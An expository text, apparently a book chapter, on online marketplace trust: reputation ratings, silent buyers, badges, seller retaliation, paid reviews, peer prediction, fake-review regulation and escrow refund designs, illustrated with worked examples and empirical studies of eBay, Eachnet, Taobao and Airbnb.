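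Two of the frauds show how little a score can mean when the site counts every transaction equally. One seller completed seven sales honestly, then waited more than three weeks for eBay to delete the details so that nobody could see what he had sold. Of his next 27 auctions, 25 were frauds, all within a week, and he then abandoned the account. Another seller built up a score of 128 before receiving 31 negative ratings in a row. Both built their reputations in order to defraud buyers later. eBay also counted ratings earned as a buyer, so a cheat could get a respectable score by buying cheap items.

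### A market before and after ratings

eBay has had ratings for nearly all of its history, so it can't show what a market looks like without them. Eachnet, once China's largest auction site, can. It opened in 1999 and added a central rating system in 2001. Cai, Jin and colleagues, in *Seller Reputation* (2014), used the selling histories of 125,135 Eachnet sellers from both periods. Since the early years had no ratings, they measured a seller's reputation by his past success in completing sales.

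Even before the site published ratings, sellers with good histories had more repeat customers, reached buyers in more regions, sold in more categories and completed a larger share of their listings. After the site introduced ratings, their lead in repeat business shrank and their lead in reaching new markets grew. This is what we would expect if a public record replaces personal experience, because buyers in a new province need that record more than returning customers do. Cai and colleagues concluded that word of mouth supports trade, but less effectively than central feedback.

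Two features of Eachnet limit how far these findings apply to other marketplaces. Buyers and sellers usually exchanged goods and money in person, so dealing with a stranger was less risky than on eBay. The site was also growing and changing in other ways during these years. Comparing established sellers with others at the same time controls for changes that affected everyone equally, but not for changes that helped one group more. Sellers with good histories gained by selling more and surviving longer, not by charging more, so prices would have been a poor guide to the value of a good history.

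### What silent buyers know

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis examined eBay's internal records of close to two million sellers and more than fifteen million transactions between 2011 and 2014. The average seller had 99.3% positive ratings, and the median seller had 100%. A score of 98%, which a buyer might think was fine, put a seller in the bottom tenth.

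The records showed three times as many complaints to customer service as negative ratings, so most unhappy buyers did not complain publicly. The scarcity of negative ratings therefore did not show that ratings had driven out the bad sellers. Dellarocas and Wood reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by statistically inferring what silent buyers thought from how buyers and sellers rated each other. According to *Reputation, Trust, and Rebates*, they estimated that eBay buyers were satisfied 78.9% of the time, although about 99% of the comments were positive. Some buyers stayed silent because they feared a retaliatory rating from the seller.

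Nosko and Tadelis proposed a different measure, effective percent positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so unrated sales lower the score. The average was 64% and the median 67%, with much more variation between sellers.

An invented example shows why a missing rating is informative about a seller. Suppose 2% of a careful seller's sales go wrong, compared with 20% of a poor seller's. Satisfied buyers leave a positive rating 70% of the time. Dissatisfied buyers leave a negative rating 10% of the time and otherwise leave none.

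| Per 100 sales | Careful seller | Poor seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that go wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Positive ratings | 68.6 | 56 |
| Negative ratings | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Share of sales with a positive rating | 69% | 56% |

The published percentages differ by three points and the effective percentages by nearly thirteen. About one poor seller in eight would still have no negative ratings after 100 sales, and so a perfect public score. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that it is still unclear how many sales it takes for ratings to reveal a seller's type, partly because nobody observes the experiences of buyers who don't rate.

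Nosko and Tadelis used buyers' later behavior, rather than ratings, to test whether their measure captured quality. People who bought from a seller with a higher effective score were more likely to buy on eBay again. This alone proves little, because careful shoppers may both choose better sellers and use eBay more. So eBay ran a randomized experiment that showed sellers with high effective scores more prominently in some buyers' search results. Those buyers were significantly more likely to purchase again than buyers who saw the usual results. Sonia Jaffe and colleagues found a similar link between quality and return visits on Airbnb in *Quality Externalities on Platforms* (2019).

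Return visits also reveal lost sales for which ratings do not penalize anyone. A buyer who has a bad experience may give up on the whole site, and most of the sales lost this way would have gone to other sellers. The seller who caused the harm therefore has too little reason to prevent it, even if his own customers never come back. Search ranking lets the marketplace shift some of the loss onto him, because it can move sales away from him without waiting for buyers to complain.

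### Why theory and practice count silence differently

Dellarocas's advice to treat missing feedback as positive suits a site that uses ratings only to punish. Nosko and Tadelis wanted to distinguish better sellers from worse ones. Any signal that differs between the two groups helps with that, even if it is often wrong about individual sales.

Suppose the careful seller in the invented example above is deciding whether to ship the $15 item. If only negative ratings trigger the penalty, a seller who cheats is penalized 10% of the time and an honest seller 0.2% of the time. The penalty must exceed about $51 to deter cheating, but it costs an honest seller only 10 cents a sale on average. If every sale without a positive rating triggers the penalty, a seller who cheats is always penalized and an honest seller is penalized 31% of the time. The penalty then has to exceed only $7.29, but it costs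 an honest seller about $2.29 a sale on average.

A marketplace that can impose a $51 penalty should not punish sellers when buyers leave no rating. But lower bids can reduce a seller's profit by only a limited amount, so Dellarocas's equilibrium fails if too few disappointed buyers leave a rating. With these error rates and a $15 item, at least about 35% of them must do so. If only 10% do, public ratings that treat silence as positive can't deter cheating at all. Treating silence as negative would restore the deterrent, but it would cost honest sellers $2.29 of a best possible profit of $9.70. Dellarocas's advice to treat silence as positive is therefore right when enough unhappy buyers leave ratings, and eBay's complaint records suggest that many did not.

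If sellers knew that a missing rating lowered their score, they would pester customers for ratings, which would annoy the customers and make the score less reliable. Nosko and Tadelis therefore recommended using the score in search ranking without publishing it. They also doubted that buyers would interpret it correctly, since the median score was 67%, which looks poor.

A hidden score can steer buyers to better sellers immediately, but it gives sellers a reason to improve only if they know roughly what the marketplace rewards. The search experiment couldn't measure this drawback of secrecy. A marketplace that wants both effects has to tell sellers some of what affects their ranking, for example that unanswered complaints will lower it, while withholding details they could manipulate.

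### Badges and who earns them

A badge is a more open way for the marketplace to reward good conduct. In 2009, eBay introduced the Top Rated Seller badge for sellers with enough sales and a good service record. The badge appeared on their listings and came with advantages such as lower fees. Buyers can read a badge as a simple yes or no, without having to know that a score of 98% is bad.

Reputation can affect who does business as well as how they behave. *Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi, 2019) used data that followed eBay sellers over time and found that reputation was a major cause of differences in price. Saeedi then estimated sellers' hidden quality and costs, and used the estimates to simulate eBay without its reputation system. In the simulation, low-quality sellers gained market share at the expense of better ones, as Akerlof's account of crowding out predicts. This result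 depends on her model of how buyers and sellers behave, since nobody has switched the system off.

The marketplace must also decide how hard the badge should be to earn. Suppose that there are equal numbers of three kinds of seller, who deliver 99%, 95% and 80% of the time, and that buyers of the $25 item will pay up to its expected value. An easy badge goes to the two better kinds, and a tough one goes only to the best. Here is the most that buyers would pay each kind:

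| Seller delivers | Easy badge | Tough badge |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | $24.25 | $24.75 |
| 95% of the time | $24.25 | $21.88 |
| 80% of the time | $20.00 | $21.88 |

The tougher standard raises the average quality of sellers with the badge and of sellers without it, even though no seller behaves differently. The middle group loses the badge, which costs those sellers $2.37 a sale. The best sellers gain because they no longer share the badge with the middle group, and the worst sellers gain because buyers now confuse them with it. A tougher badge should therefore attract more new sellers of both the highest and lowest quality.

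In *Raising the Bar* (2023), Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis studied eBay's move in 2009 from an older badge to the more demanding Top Rated one. The change removed the badge from more sellers in some product categories than in others, so they compared the categories it affected strongly with those it barely affected. More sellers entered the strongly affected categories, and the newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers. A marketplace that tightens its badge standard to improve quality may therefore also attract more very bad sellers, unless it has a way to remove them.

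A badge motivates sellers who are close to the threshold for earning it. Sellers far below the threshold have no realistic chance, and those comfortably above it can lapse a few times without losing the badge. Dellarocas found the same weakness in rules that forgive a fixed share of bad ratings. In 2016, eBay removed most buyer reports from the Top Rated criteria and relied more on things it could observe directly, such as whether the seller shipped on time. Hui, Ginger Jin and Meng Liu found in *Designing Quality Certificates* (2022) that sellers improved on the measures the new badge rewarded. Sellers control whether they ship on time, so a badge based on that penalizes fewer honest sellers for bad luck. But a seller can ship promptly and still send an item that is worse than described, and only the buyer can report that.

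## How to get truthful ratings from buyers

A buyer learns whether a seller was honest only after her own sale is over, so the few minutes she spends rating him help only later buyers. A buyer who values those minutes at 50 cents and cares only about herself won't leave a rating, even if the next buyer would pay several dollars to know what happened. Many people rate sellers anyway, out of gratitude, anger or a sense of duty. But a marketplace that relies on these motives gets too few ratings from buyers who are afraid to complain, and it has no defence against people who lie for money.

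### Sellers who retaliate

Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and the site published each rating immediately. If a buyer left a bad rating first, the seller could give her one in return. Many buyers minded because they also sold things under the same eBay score.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) looked for retaliation in about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. When both traders left a bad rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers' negative ratings came a median of 18 hours after a negative rating from the buyer, and three days after a positive one. The two ratings also matched more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared annoyance over a bad sale could explain matching complaints, but it can't explain why the order of the ratings mattered.

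Some buyers protected themselves by waiting to rate. In more than 70% of the sales where the buyer complained and the seller did not, the buyer had rated second. Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, in *Last Minute Feedback*, quote an eBay user who advised others to "wait until the 90 day feedback period is nearly up", so that the seller would have only hours to respond.

Sellers had practical as well as emotional reasons to retaliate against bad ratings. Future buyers who saw the retaliation in a seller's record might hesitate to complain. Two traders could also agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, so a seller who retaliated could offer to withdraw his rating if the buyer withdrew hers. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues found that traders cooperated more when one party could withdraw a rating without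 the other's consent. eBay eventually abolished mutual withdrawal.

Fear of retaliation lowers the detection rate, *d*. Suppose 40% of cheated buyers in the $15 sale would complain if they didn't fear retaliation, but fear keeps half of them quiet. Then *d* falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the smallest penalty that deters cheating rises from $12.50 to $25, even if honest sellers never receive a bad rating.

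However, the habit of returning ratings also produced useful information. Sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them, and only 51% of those who had not. Many sellers gave a positive rating in exchange for one, which recorded good sales that would otherwise have gone unrated. Bolton and colleagues therefore tested two designs that might stop the retaliation without losing the ratings. In one, the site hides both ratings until both traders have submitted them or the deadline has passed. In the other, the site keeps the old ratings but lets the buyer add a detailed score that the seller can't trace to her.

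They tested these rules on 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three students bid for an item and a fourth sold it, deciding after the auction how much of its value to deliver. Buyers had no way to cheat, so a bad rating from a seller could only be retaliation. Under eBay's old rules, the students realized 47% of the value that trade could have created. The untraceable score raised this by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised it by 16%, but that difference could be due to chance. Buyers who received mediocre quality gave harsher ratings under both new designs. However, hiding the ratings reduced the share of buyers who left one from about 80% to 68%.

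eBay introduced the untraceable scores in May 2007. A year later it went further and stopped sellers from leaving anything but positive ratings, explaining that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the scores to measure the effect of this second change on about 15,000 users. Buyers had been able to leave the scores without fear since 2007, so a rise after May 2008 should reflect better service, not a change in how frank buyers were.

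The average score rose from 4.71 to 4.76 out of 5, enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th because sellers' scores were so close together. Sellers in the lower half of the ranking improved nearly three times as much as those in the upper half. The rate at which sellers left the site did not jump, so Klein and colleagues concluded that the change worked mainly by reducing moral hazard, meaning that existing sellers took more care. They also read 470 earlier complaints, in which 43% of buyers mentioned poor communication, which is easy to fix, and another 38% reported receiving nothing.

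Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, examined the same change and attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a bad seller can lose customers without closing their account. In Klein and colleagues' data, sellers in the weaker half each received about 39 scores a month before the change. Afterward, that number fell by about 0.6 each month, while the stronger half's held steady.

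Under one-sided ratings, buyers can threaten sellers with a bad rating, but sellers cannot do the same to buyers. Some eBay sellers told Bolton and colleagues that buyers had blackmailed them this way. eBay could accept this risk because buyers paid in advance and had few other ways to cheat. Airbnb could not rely on one-sided ratings, because a guest can damage a home and the next host needs to know about it. In July 2014, Airbnb began hiding reviews until both sides had written one or 14 days had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found in an experiment that this led people to write more reviews, partly because they were curious to see what the other side had written. People retaliated less and traded fewer compliments, and ratings fell. The franker reviews did not reduce adverse selection among hosts.

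### Paying buyers who would otherwise stay silent

Suppose half of all sellers are reliable and deliver the item as described 90% of the time, while the other half do so only 30% of the time. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to $15 for the $25 item. She would pay up to $22.50 if she knew the seller was reliable and up to $7.50 if she knew the seller was unreliable.

In *Reputation, Trust, and Rebates*, Lingfang Li analysed a market like this one. If rating is 50 cents' worth of trouble for every buyer, selfish buyers never rate, so nobody learns which sellers are reliable. Every seller still receives $15, so reliable sellers earn $7.50 a sale less than they deserve and unreliable sellers earn $7.50 more. If reliable sellers can't cover their costs at $15, they leave, and the price falls to $7.50.

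Li proposes letting sellers promise a rebate to any buyer who rates them, whether the rating is good or bad. In an auction, a buyer who expects a $1 rebate and values the effort of rating at 50 cents will bid 50 cents more, so the seller's net cost is only the 50 cents that covers her effort.

Li proved that there is no equilibrium in which only reliable sellers make this offer. If there were, buyers would take the offer as proof of reliability, and an unreliable seller could copy it and earn $22 a sale instead of $7.50. In the equilibrium Li found, both kinds of seller offer rebates at first, because buyers assume that a seller who doesn't is unreliable. The unreliable sellers stop once buyers can identify them from their ratings. This works if the cost of rating is less than the gap between the two prices multiplied by the share of unreliable sellers, which comes to $7.50 here. It can fail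 for cheap goods, as in Li's example of a $10 book for which buyers would pay a reliable seller only 50 cents more than an unreliable one.

Taobao introduced rebates for feedback in March 2012, after Li suggested the idea to the research arm of Taobao's owner, Alibaba. The seller deposits money with Taobao, which pays a rebate in cash or coupons to buyers who leave informative comments. An algorithm assesses each comment's length and content, but not whether it is favorable. In *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016) studied nearly seven million sales by 12,857 sellers. An item sold about 30% more when its seller offered a rebate, and buyers wrote longer comments but not more positive ones. The rebates were small (one was worth half a yuan, or about eight US cents), so the discount alone can hardly explain the increase in sales.

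Better sellers were more likely to offer rebates. In the published 2020 version of their study, Li and colleagues report that sellers used rebates most for good products without established feedback. Buyers therefore had reason to treat a rebate as a sign of quality, much as customers in Klein and Leffler's model treat expensive advertising. The study compares each item with itself at different times, but sellers may have offered rebates at the same time as they made other sales efforts.

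It probably matters that Taobao, not the seller, decides who has earned the money. Li and colleagues mention experiments on eBay in which sellers offered buyers money for any feedback, good or bad. Buyers rated those sellers more often but also more favorably, perhaps because a gift makes people reluctant to complain.

Marketplaces can also pay for reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. When a guest had not written a review after eight or nine days, Airbnb sent a reminder and, for half of the listings, also offered a $25 coupon for writing one.

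The coupon raised the share of Airbnb guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. Both results suggest that the coupon drew reviews from less satisfied guests who would not otherwise have left one. But the reviews did not help the market. The listings sold no more nights, earned no more revenue and received no fewer complaints. Later guests at these listings also used Airbnb less afterwards, which suggests that they were a worse match for the places they booked.

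Fradkin and Holtz offer several explanations. Most listings soon got reviews without any coupon. Airbnb showed a listing's star rating only after it had three ratings, and rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one extra rating rarely changed what guests saw. The coupon also attracted guests on tight budgets, and paid reviews described worse stays than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars. Paying for reviews may be more useful where newcomers have trouble getting their first one. Fradkin and Holtz cite Amanda Pallais's experiment in an online labor market, where hiring and reviewing new workers greatly increased later demand for their work.

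### Paying for ratings that predict other ratings

A rebate for leaving a rating compensates a buyer for her time but gives her no reason to tell the truth. If the seller offers her $2 for a good rating, she can take both payments. The marketplace never saw the parcel, so it can't check her rating directly, but it can compare it with other buyers' ratings of the same seller. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser based a payment rule on this comparison in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) and called it peer prediction.

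The rule works because a buyer can infer something about other buyers' experiences from her own. With the two kinds of seller above, 60% of all sales go well. A buyer whose item was good has reason to think the seller is reliable, so she puts the chance that another of his buyers was satisfied at 75%, while a buyer whose item was bad puts it at 37.5%.

The site asks each buyer only whether the item was good or bad. It turns her answer into the matching forecast, *p*, of the probability that another buyer will say "good", and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. If the other buyer says "good", she receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars, and if the other buyer says "bad", she receives 1 − *p*² dollars. Under this quadratic scoring rule, her expected payment falls by the square of the difference between *p* and the probability she actually believes.

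| Her answer | Other buyer says "good" | Other buyer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 94 cents | 44 cents |
| "Bad" | 61 cents | 86 cents |

If the other buyer is honest, a buyer with a good item expects 81 cents for rating truthfully and 67 cents for lying. Under the same condition, a buyer with a bad item expects 77 cents for rating truthfully and 63 cents for lying. Honesty earns 14 cents more in both cases, so it is an equilibrium. The 14-cent difference is the square of the gap between 0.75 and 0.375. The site can fund the rewards by charging raters a fee in advance.

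A seller who offers $2 for a good rating outbids a 14-cent reward for honesty. The site can outbid him by making the payments larger, and it can limit the cost by subtracting any amount that depends only on the other buyer's rating, since this doesn't affect a buyer's own choice of rating. To keep the 14-cent reward, it can pay 33 cents when both buyers say "good", 42 cents when both say "bad" and nothing when they disagree, which averages 25 cents a rating. To counter a $2 bribe, these payments must be about 14 times larger and average $3.60, over a third of the seller's $10 profit. Buyers who fear retaliation also need extra pay. Bolton and colleagues note that Miller and his co-authors did not consider this problem.

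The incentive is also weakest when the site already has the most information about a seller. If that information makes it 99% likely that the seller is reliable, a buyer who has a good experience expects 90% of the seller's other customers to be satisfied, while a buyer who has a bad one expects 86%. The reward for honesty shrinks from 14 cents to about a seventh of a cent.

A more basic weakness is that honesty is not the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "good", each buyer receives 94 cents, and a disappointed buyer who told the truth would receive 61. If everyone always says "bad", each receives 86 cents. Honest buyers average 79 cents, so both kinds of useless rating pay more than the truth. Dispute services that pay jurors for agreeing with one another have the same weakness.

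In a 2005 paper, the computer scientists Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed removing the useless equilibria by mixing in some reports that the site can trust, which it might get by buying items itself. With the payments in the table, if the site compares a buyer's report with a trusted one more than 75% of the time, honesty is her best choice whatever the other buyers say. This needn't require many test purchases, because the site can compare one trusted report with many buyers' reports as long as it keeps the trusted one secret.

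In 2007 they studied buyers who collude. One of their ideas was to compare each rating with several others and withhold the reward when everyone agrees. For example, the site could compare each buyer with three others and pay her $1 only if exactly two of them gave the same answer as she did. Four buyers who all say "good" would then earn nothing. When the others are honest, a satisfied buyer expects 23 cents for telling the truth and 13 cents for lying, while a disappointed buyer expects 39 cents for the truth and 20 cents for lying.

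Buyers who can talk and share money could still beat this rule. If four buyers agree that three will say "good" and one will say "bad", they collect $3 between them, while four honest buyers collect about $1.17 on average. No payment rule can fix this if everyone whose ratings the site compares is colluding, because they can work out which set of answers pays most and submit it regardless of their actual experiences. The site needs some raters whom the group can't recruit.

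People do find the useless equilibria in practice. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game with peer prediction payments, and the players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing. Without those payments, most players told the truth. Paying for agreement may therefore make ratings worse in an ordinary sale, where a buyer has little to gain by lying, but it makes more sense where someone is already paying her to lie.

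### Ratings for sale

Sellers buy ratings because good ones are valuable, especially early on. An unreliable newcomer in the example above can charge $15. If buyers trust ratings, one good rating raises their estimate of the chance that he is reliable from 50% to 75%, and they will pay him $18.75. A second raises the price to $21. If he gets these ratings by having friends buy the item and secretly refunding them, and the marketplace takes a 10% commission, each sham sale costs him about $1.50 to $2. The extra $6 he can charge on his next real sale more than covers both. Once buyers expect this, they stop believing good ratings, and honest newcomers lose the chance to prove themselves.

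Marketplaces can make fake ratings more expensive by accepting ratings only from people who have bought something. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier tested how much this matters in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). They compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could write one, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Because fake reviews are written to look real, the researchers looked at which hotels had the most to gain from them rather than trying to identify individual fakes.

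Independent hotels with small owners had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. A small owner keeps all the benefit of a fake review, while the manager of a chain hotel risks the reputation of the whole chain. Hotels with a competitor next door had relatively more one-star and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and the difference was larger when the neighbor was an independent hotel with a small owner. Differences between the two sites' users are an unlikely explanation, because TripAdvisor's users have no obvious reason to particularly dislike hotels with such neighbors. Fake reviews therefore include attacks on rivals, which sellers can't prevent by being honest themselves.

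Requiring reviewers to buy the product doesn't prevent fake reviews if the seller refunds the purchase. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who used private Facebook groups to recruit people to buy a product, leave a five-star review and get their money back. The products' ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. After they stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many real customers found the products worse than they expected.

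A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and using threats to suppress bad ones. The ban on conditional payments doesn't cover rebates like Taobao's, which don't depend on what the buyer says. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

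Few fake reviewers get caught, so the penalty has to be large to deter them, but the FTC can collect much less than the judgment it announces. In 2019, the FTC accused Cure Encapsulations, which sold weight-loss pills, of paying a website for five-star Amazon reviews. The settlement set a judgment of $12.8 million but suspended it once the owner had paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes. In December 2025, the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the new rule.

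The European Union bans fake reviews too, and it also regulates the sites that publish them, which are easier to find and fine than thousands of small sellers abroad. Since May 2022, a trader that displays reviews has had to tell consumers whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. It may not claim that they do unless it has taken reasonable steps to verify this. Just before these rules took effect, the European Commission and national authorities checked 223 large websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure that their reviews were authentic. In November 2026, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Temu lenkt ein* (2026) that the Chinese marketplace Temu had made commitments to the Commission, including to be clearer about prices and reviews.

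## Escrow, refunds and false claims by buyers

Ratings punish a seller through his later sales, so they do little to deter someone who is about to leave or who can buy good reviews. Escrow deters cheating within a single sale. The buyer pays $15 to the marketplace, which tells the seller that it has the money and pays him only after she confirms that the item has arrived. He makes $10 if he ships and nothing if he doesn't, so he has no reason to cheat, even if he will never sell again and can change his name for free.

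If the marketplace refunds the $15 in escrow whenever the buyer says that nothing came, a selfish buyer who has received the item will say so too, because she then has a $25 item for free. The seller can predict this, so he doesn't ship. Escrow with refunds on demand therefore has the same weakness as seller-first trade, except that the temptation to cheat is now the buyer's and has grown from $5 to $15.

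Requiring the buyer to return the item before she gets a refund removes much of this temptation. A buyer with a good item would have to give up something worth $25 to her to recover $15, so she keeps it. A buyer with a broken item gives up nothing of value by sending it back. The seller in this sale has no use for a returned item, but the rule deters false claims even if he throws it away. But the rule costs return postage on every true complaint, and it doesn't stop a buyer who says the parcel never came, posts back an empty box, or uses the item for a week before returning it.

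### A refund that depends on another buyer

Suppose 10% of parcels go missing or break however careful the seller is. *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms* (Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes, 2011) presents an escrow rule for this case that never gives a buyer a reason to lie.

The marketplace pairs two people who buy from the same seller. Each pays $15 into escrow, the seller decides whether to ship to each of them, and each then reports a good or a bad outcome. The seller receives a buyer's $15 only if that buyer reports a good outcome. A buyer's own report doesn't affect her refund. She gets her $15 back if the other buyer reports a bad outcome, and otherwise she doesn't.

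If buyers tell the truth, a seller who ships has a 90% chance of receiving $15 and spends $5, so he expects to earn $8.50. If he keeps the item, he earns nothing. He therefore ships at any price above 5/0.9, or about $5.56. In the deterrence condition, the penalty *F* is the price, the detection rate is 1 and the false-penalty rate is 0.1.

Here is what an honest buyer gains or loses, with the probability of each result:

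| | Other buyer reports good | Other buyer reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Her item arrives | +$10 (81%) | +$25 (9%) |
| Her item doesn't arrive | −$15 (9%) | $0 (1%) |

Her average gain is $9. The refund averages $1.50, which equals what she should expect to lose through missing parcels, even though buyers who lose a parcel usually don't get a refund and some whose parcels arrive do. If she values the item at *v* and pays *p*, she expects to gain 0.9 × (*v* − *p*), which is positive whenever the item is worth more to her than its price. Witkowski and colleagues assume an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and in that auction she can safely bid her full value.

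The marketplace could also keep the money whenever a buyer complains. Buyers still couldn't gain by lying, but they would bid only 90% of what the item is worth to them. Someone who values it at $6 would bid $5.40, and the seller wouldn't ship for less than $5.56. The sale would fail even though a 90% chance of a $6 benefit is worth more than the $5 cost. A flat $1.50 rebate to every buyer would let it go ahead, but the marketplace would have to know that exactly 10% of this seller's parcels go wrong. Pairing buyers produces the right average refund without that knowledge. The marketplace also doesn't need to know the seller's costs or the buyers' values, and it publishes no ratings, so sellers have no record to escape.

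The policy's weakness is its risk to ordinary shoppers. In 9% of sales, an honest buyer pays $15 and is left with nothing. The model assumes people care only about averages, but few customers would accept this policy if a rival site simply refunded missing parcels. The marketplace can make refunds vary less by basing each one on several other buyers' reports. Everyone then gets a small refund instead of a few people getting a large one, but the unlucky buyer still bears most of her loss.

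### Spite, bribes and sham sales

Under this rule, a buyer receives the same amount whether she lies or tells the truth. If a slow reply annoyed her, she could make the seller lose $15 at no cost to herself. Bribery is a bigger danger. A seller who kept the item could offer the disappointed buyer $1 for a good report. A selfish buyer would accept, and the seller would earn $14 instead of $8.50.

Witkowski and colleagues add small peer prediction payments so that buyers are no longer indifferent between honest and false reports. Even tiny payments are enough if a buyer has no other motive to lie. But a one-cent reward doesn't offset a $1 bribe, and larger rewards encourage collusion.

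Two friends could also abuse refunds by buying from the same seller and both reporting a bad outcome, so that each keeps her item and gets her money back. The marketplace can discourage this by pairing each buyer with a random buyer from a different seller. If 1,002 sales finish that day, each friend's chance of being paired with the other is about one in a thousand, so the plan is worth about 1.5 cents to her.

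Random pairing doesn't stop a seller from buying from himself. He lists an item, pays $15 through a second account, ships nothing and reports a good outcome. He gets the $15 back, plus a 10% chance of a refund, worth $1.50 on average. If prices are equal, the honest buyer in the pair bears that loss, because her own chance of a refund has fallen to zero. Only the cost of staging the sale deters the seller. Witkowski and colleagues pointed to eBay's fee at the time, 9% of the price, and expected fewer than 9% of sales to go wrong. In this example the fee is $1.35, slightly less than the seller's average gain. If only 1% of parcels went wrong, he would gain 15 cents on average, well below the fee.

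The budget balances exactly when the two prices match, because each payment the marketplace withholds from a seller funds the other buyer's refund. Suppose one item costs $15 and the other $10. If only the buyer of the cheaper item complains, the marketplace pays out $5 more than it took in. If only the other buyer complains, it keeps $5. The two cases are equally likely, so the marketplace breaks even on average, which is good enough for a large site that can also pair sales of similar price.

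### Would a seller ask for so little?

Witkowski and colleagues also say that their mechanism is efficient, meaning that every worthwhile sale goes through. That is surprising given a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. In their setting, one buyer and one seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that, even if nobody can steal anything, no mechanism can complete every worthwhile trade while also making honesty each party's best choice, leaving each of them expecting to gain from joining, and running without outside money.

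The efficiency proof avoids the conflict by fixing the seller's reserve price, the least he will accept, at his cost adjusted for lost parcels, which is $5.56 here. The paper shows that he can't do better with a lower reserve, but it doesn't rule out a higher one, which a seller who wants profit will usually choose.

Suppose there is one bidder, and the seller knows only that her value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $30. With a reserve price *m*, his expected profit is

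(1 − *m*/30) × (0.9*m* − 5).

A reserve of $5.56 earns the seller nothing, because a lone bidder pays exactly the reserve. His best reserve is about $17.78, which earns him $4.48 on average. He then sells 41% of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 81% of the time, so he loses about half of the worthwhile sales. With five such bidders, his best reserve is the same, but it blocks only about 7% of sales, because at least one bidder usually exceeds it.

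So the mechanism doesn't overturn the theorem. Escrow can stop the seller from keeping both the money and the item, but not from holding out for a better price. In a sale like the $25 item, where both sides know the values, this problem doesn't arise and the escrow rule prevents no trades.

### What guarantees do in practice

Real marketplaces have mostly kept to refunding buyers who lose out, and they try to detect false claims by investigating. eBay introduced its Buyer Protection in September 2010 and decides claims partly from the trading histories of both sides. If the marketplace takes the refund from the seller, the seller's penalty is the price, so the deterrence condition becomes (*d* − *q*) × 15 > 5. Refunds alone then deter fraud if a cheating seller's probability of having to pay exceeds an honest seller's by more than about 33 percentage points. At a price of $7, the gap has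 to exceed about 71 points.

*Reputation and Regulations* estimates that eBay's guarantee raised total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, by 2.9%. Sellers offered better quality and weak sellers left the site at a higher rate, so the guarantee reduced both moral hazard and adverse selection. It also reduced the premium buyers paid to sellers with a reputation badge. Buyers who can get their money back have less reason to pay more for a trustworthy seller, so guarantees partly replace reputation.

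Earlier evidence from the Chinese auction site Eachnet is much less favorable. *More Trusting, Less Trust?* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compares periods in which the site's guarantee was more and less generous. From October 2001, Eachnet reimbursed cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of completed sales in full. In September 2002, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of any loss.

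Where the guarantee was more generous, sellers received fewer positive ratings and more official warnings for cheating. Fewer listings sold, those that did brought higher prices, and product categories had fewer sellers and listings. In the study's model, this happens because protected buyers pay higher prices, which attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones and make each fraud more profitable.

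Much of the difference between the two sites probably comes from who pays for the refund. Eachnet's traders exchanged money away from the site, so Eachnet had no payment to withhold. It reimbursed buyers itself and could punish sellers only through warnings and expulsion. In the $15 sale, such a guarantee makes the buyer willing to pay regardless of the seller's reputation, but the seller still saves $5 by cheating and loses no more than before. eBay generally recovers refunds from the seller, so the same $15 protects the buyer and punishes the cheat. The Eachnet results are also correlations from a young, fast-changing market.

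A marketplace can have many claims to judge even when few sales go wrong. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), eBay had 44 million sales in the United States in October 2011, and buyers disputed about 1% of them. That is roughly 440,000 disputes in a month, most presumably over sums too small to justify spending an hour on each.

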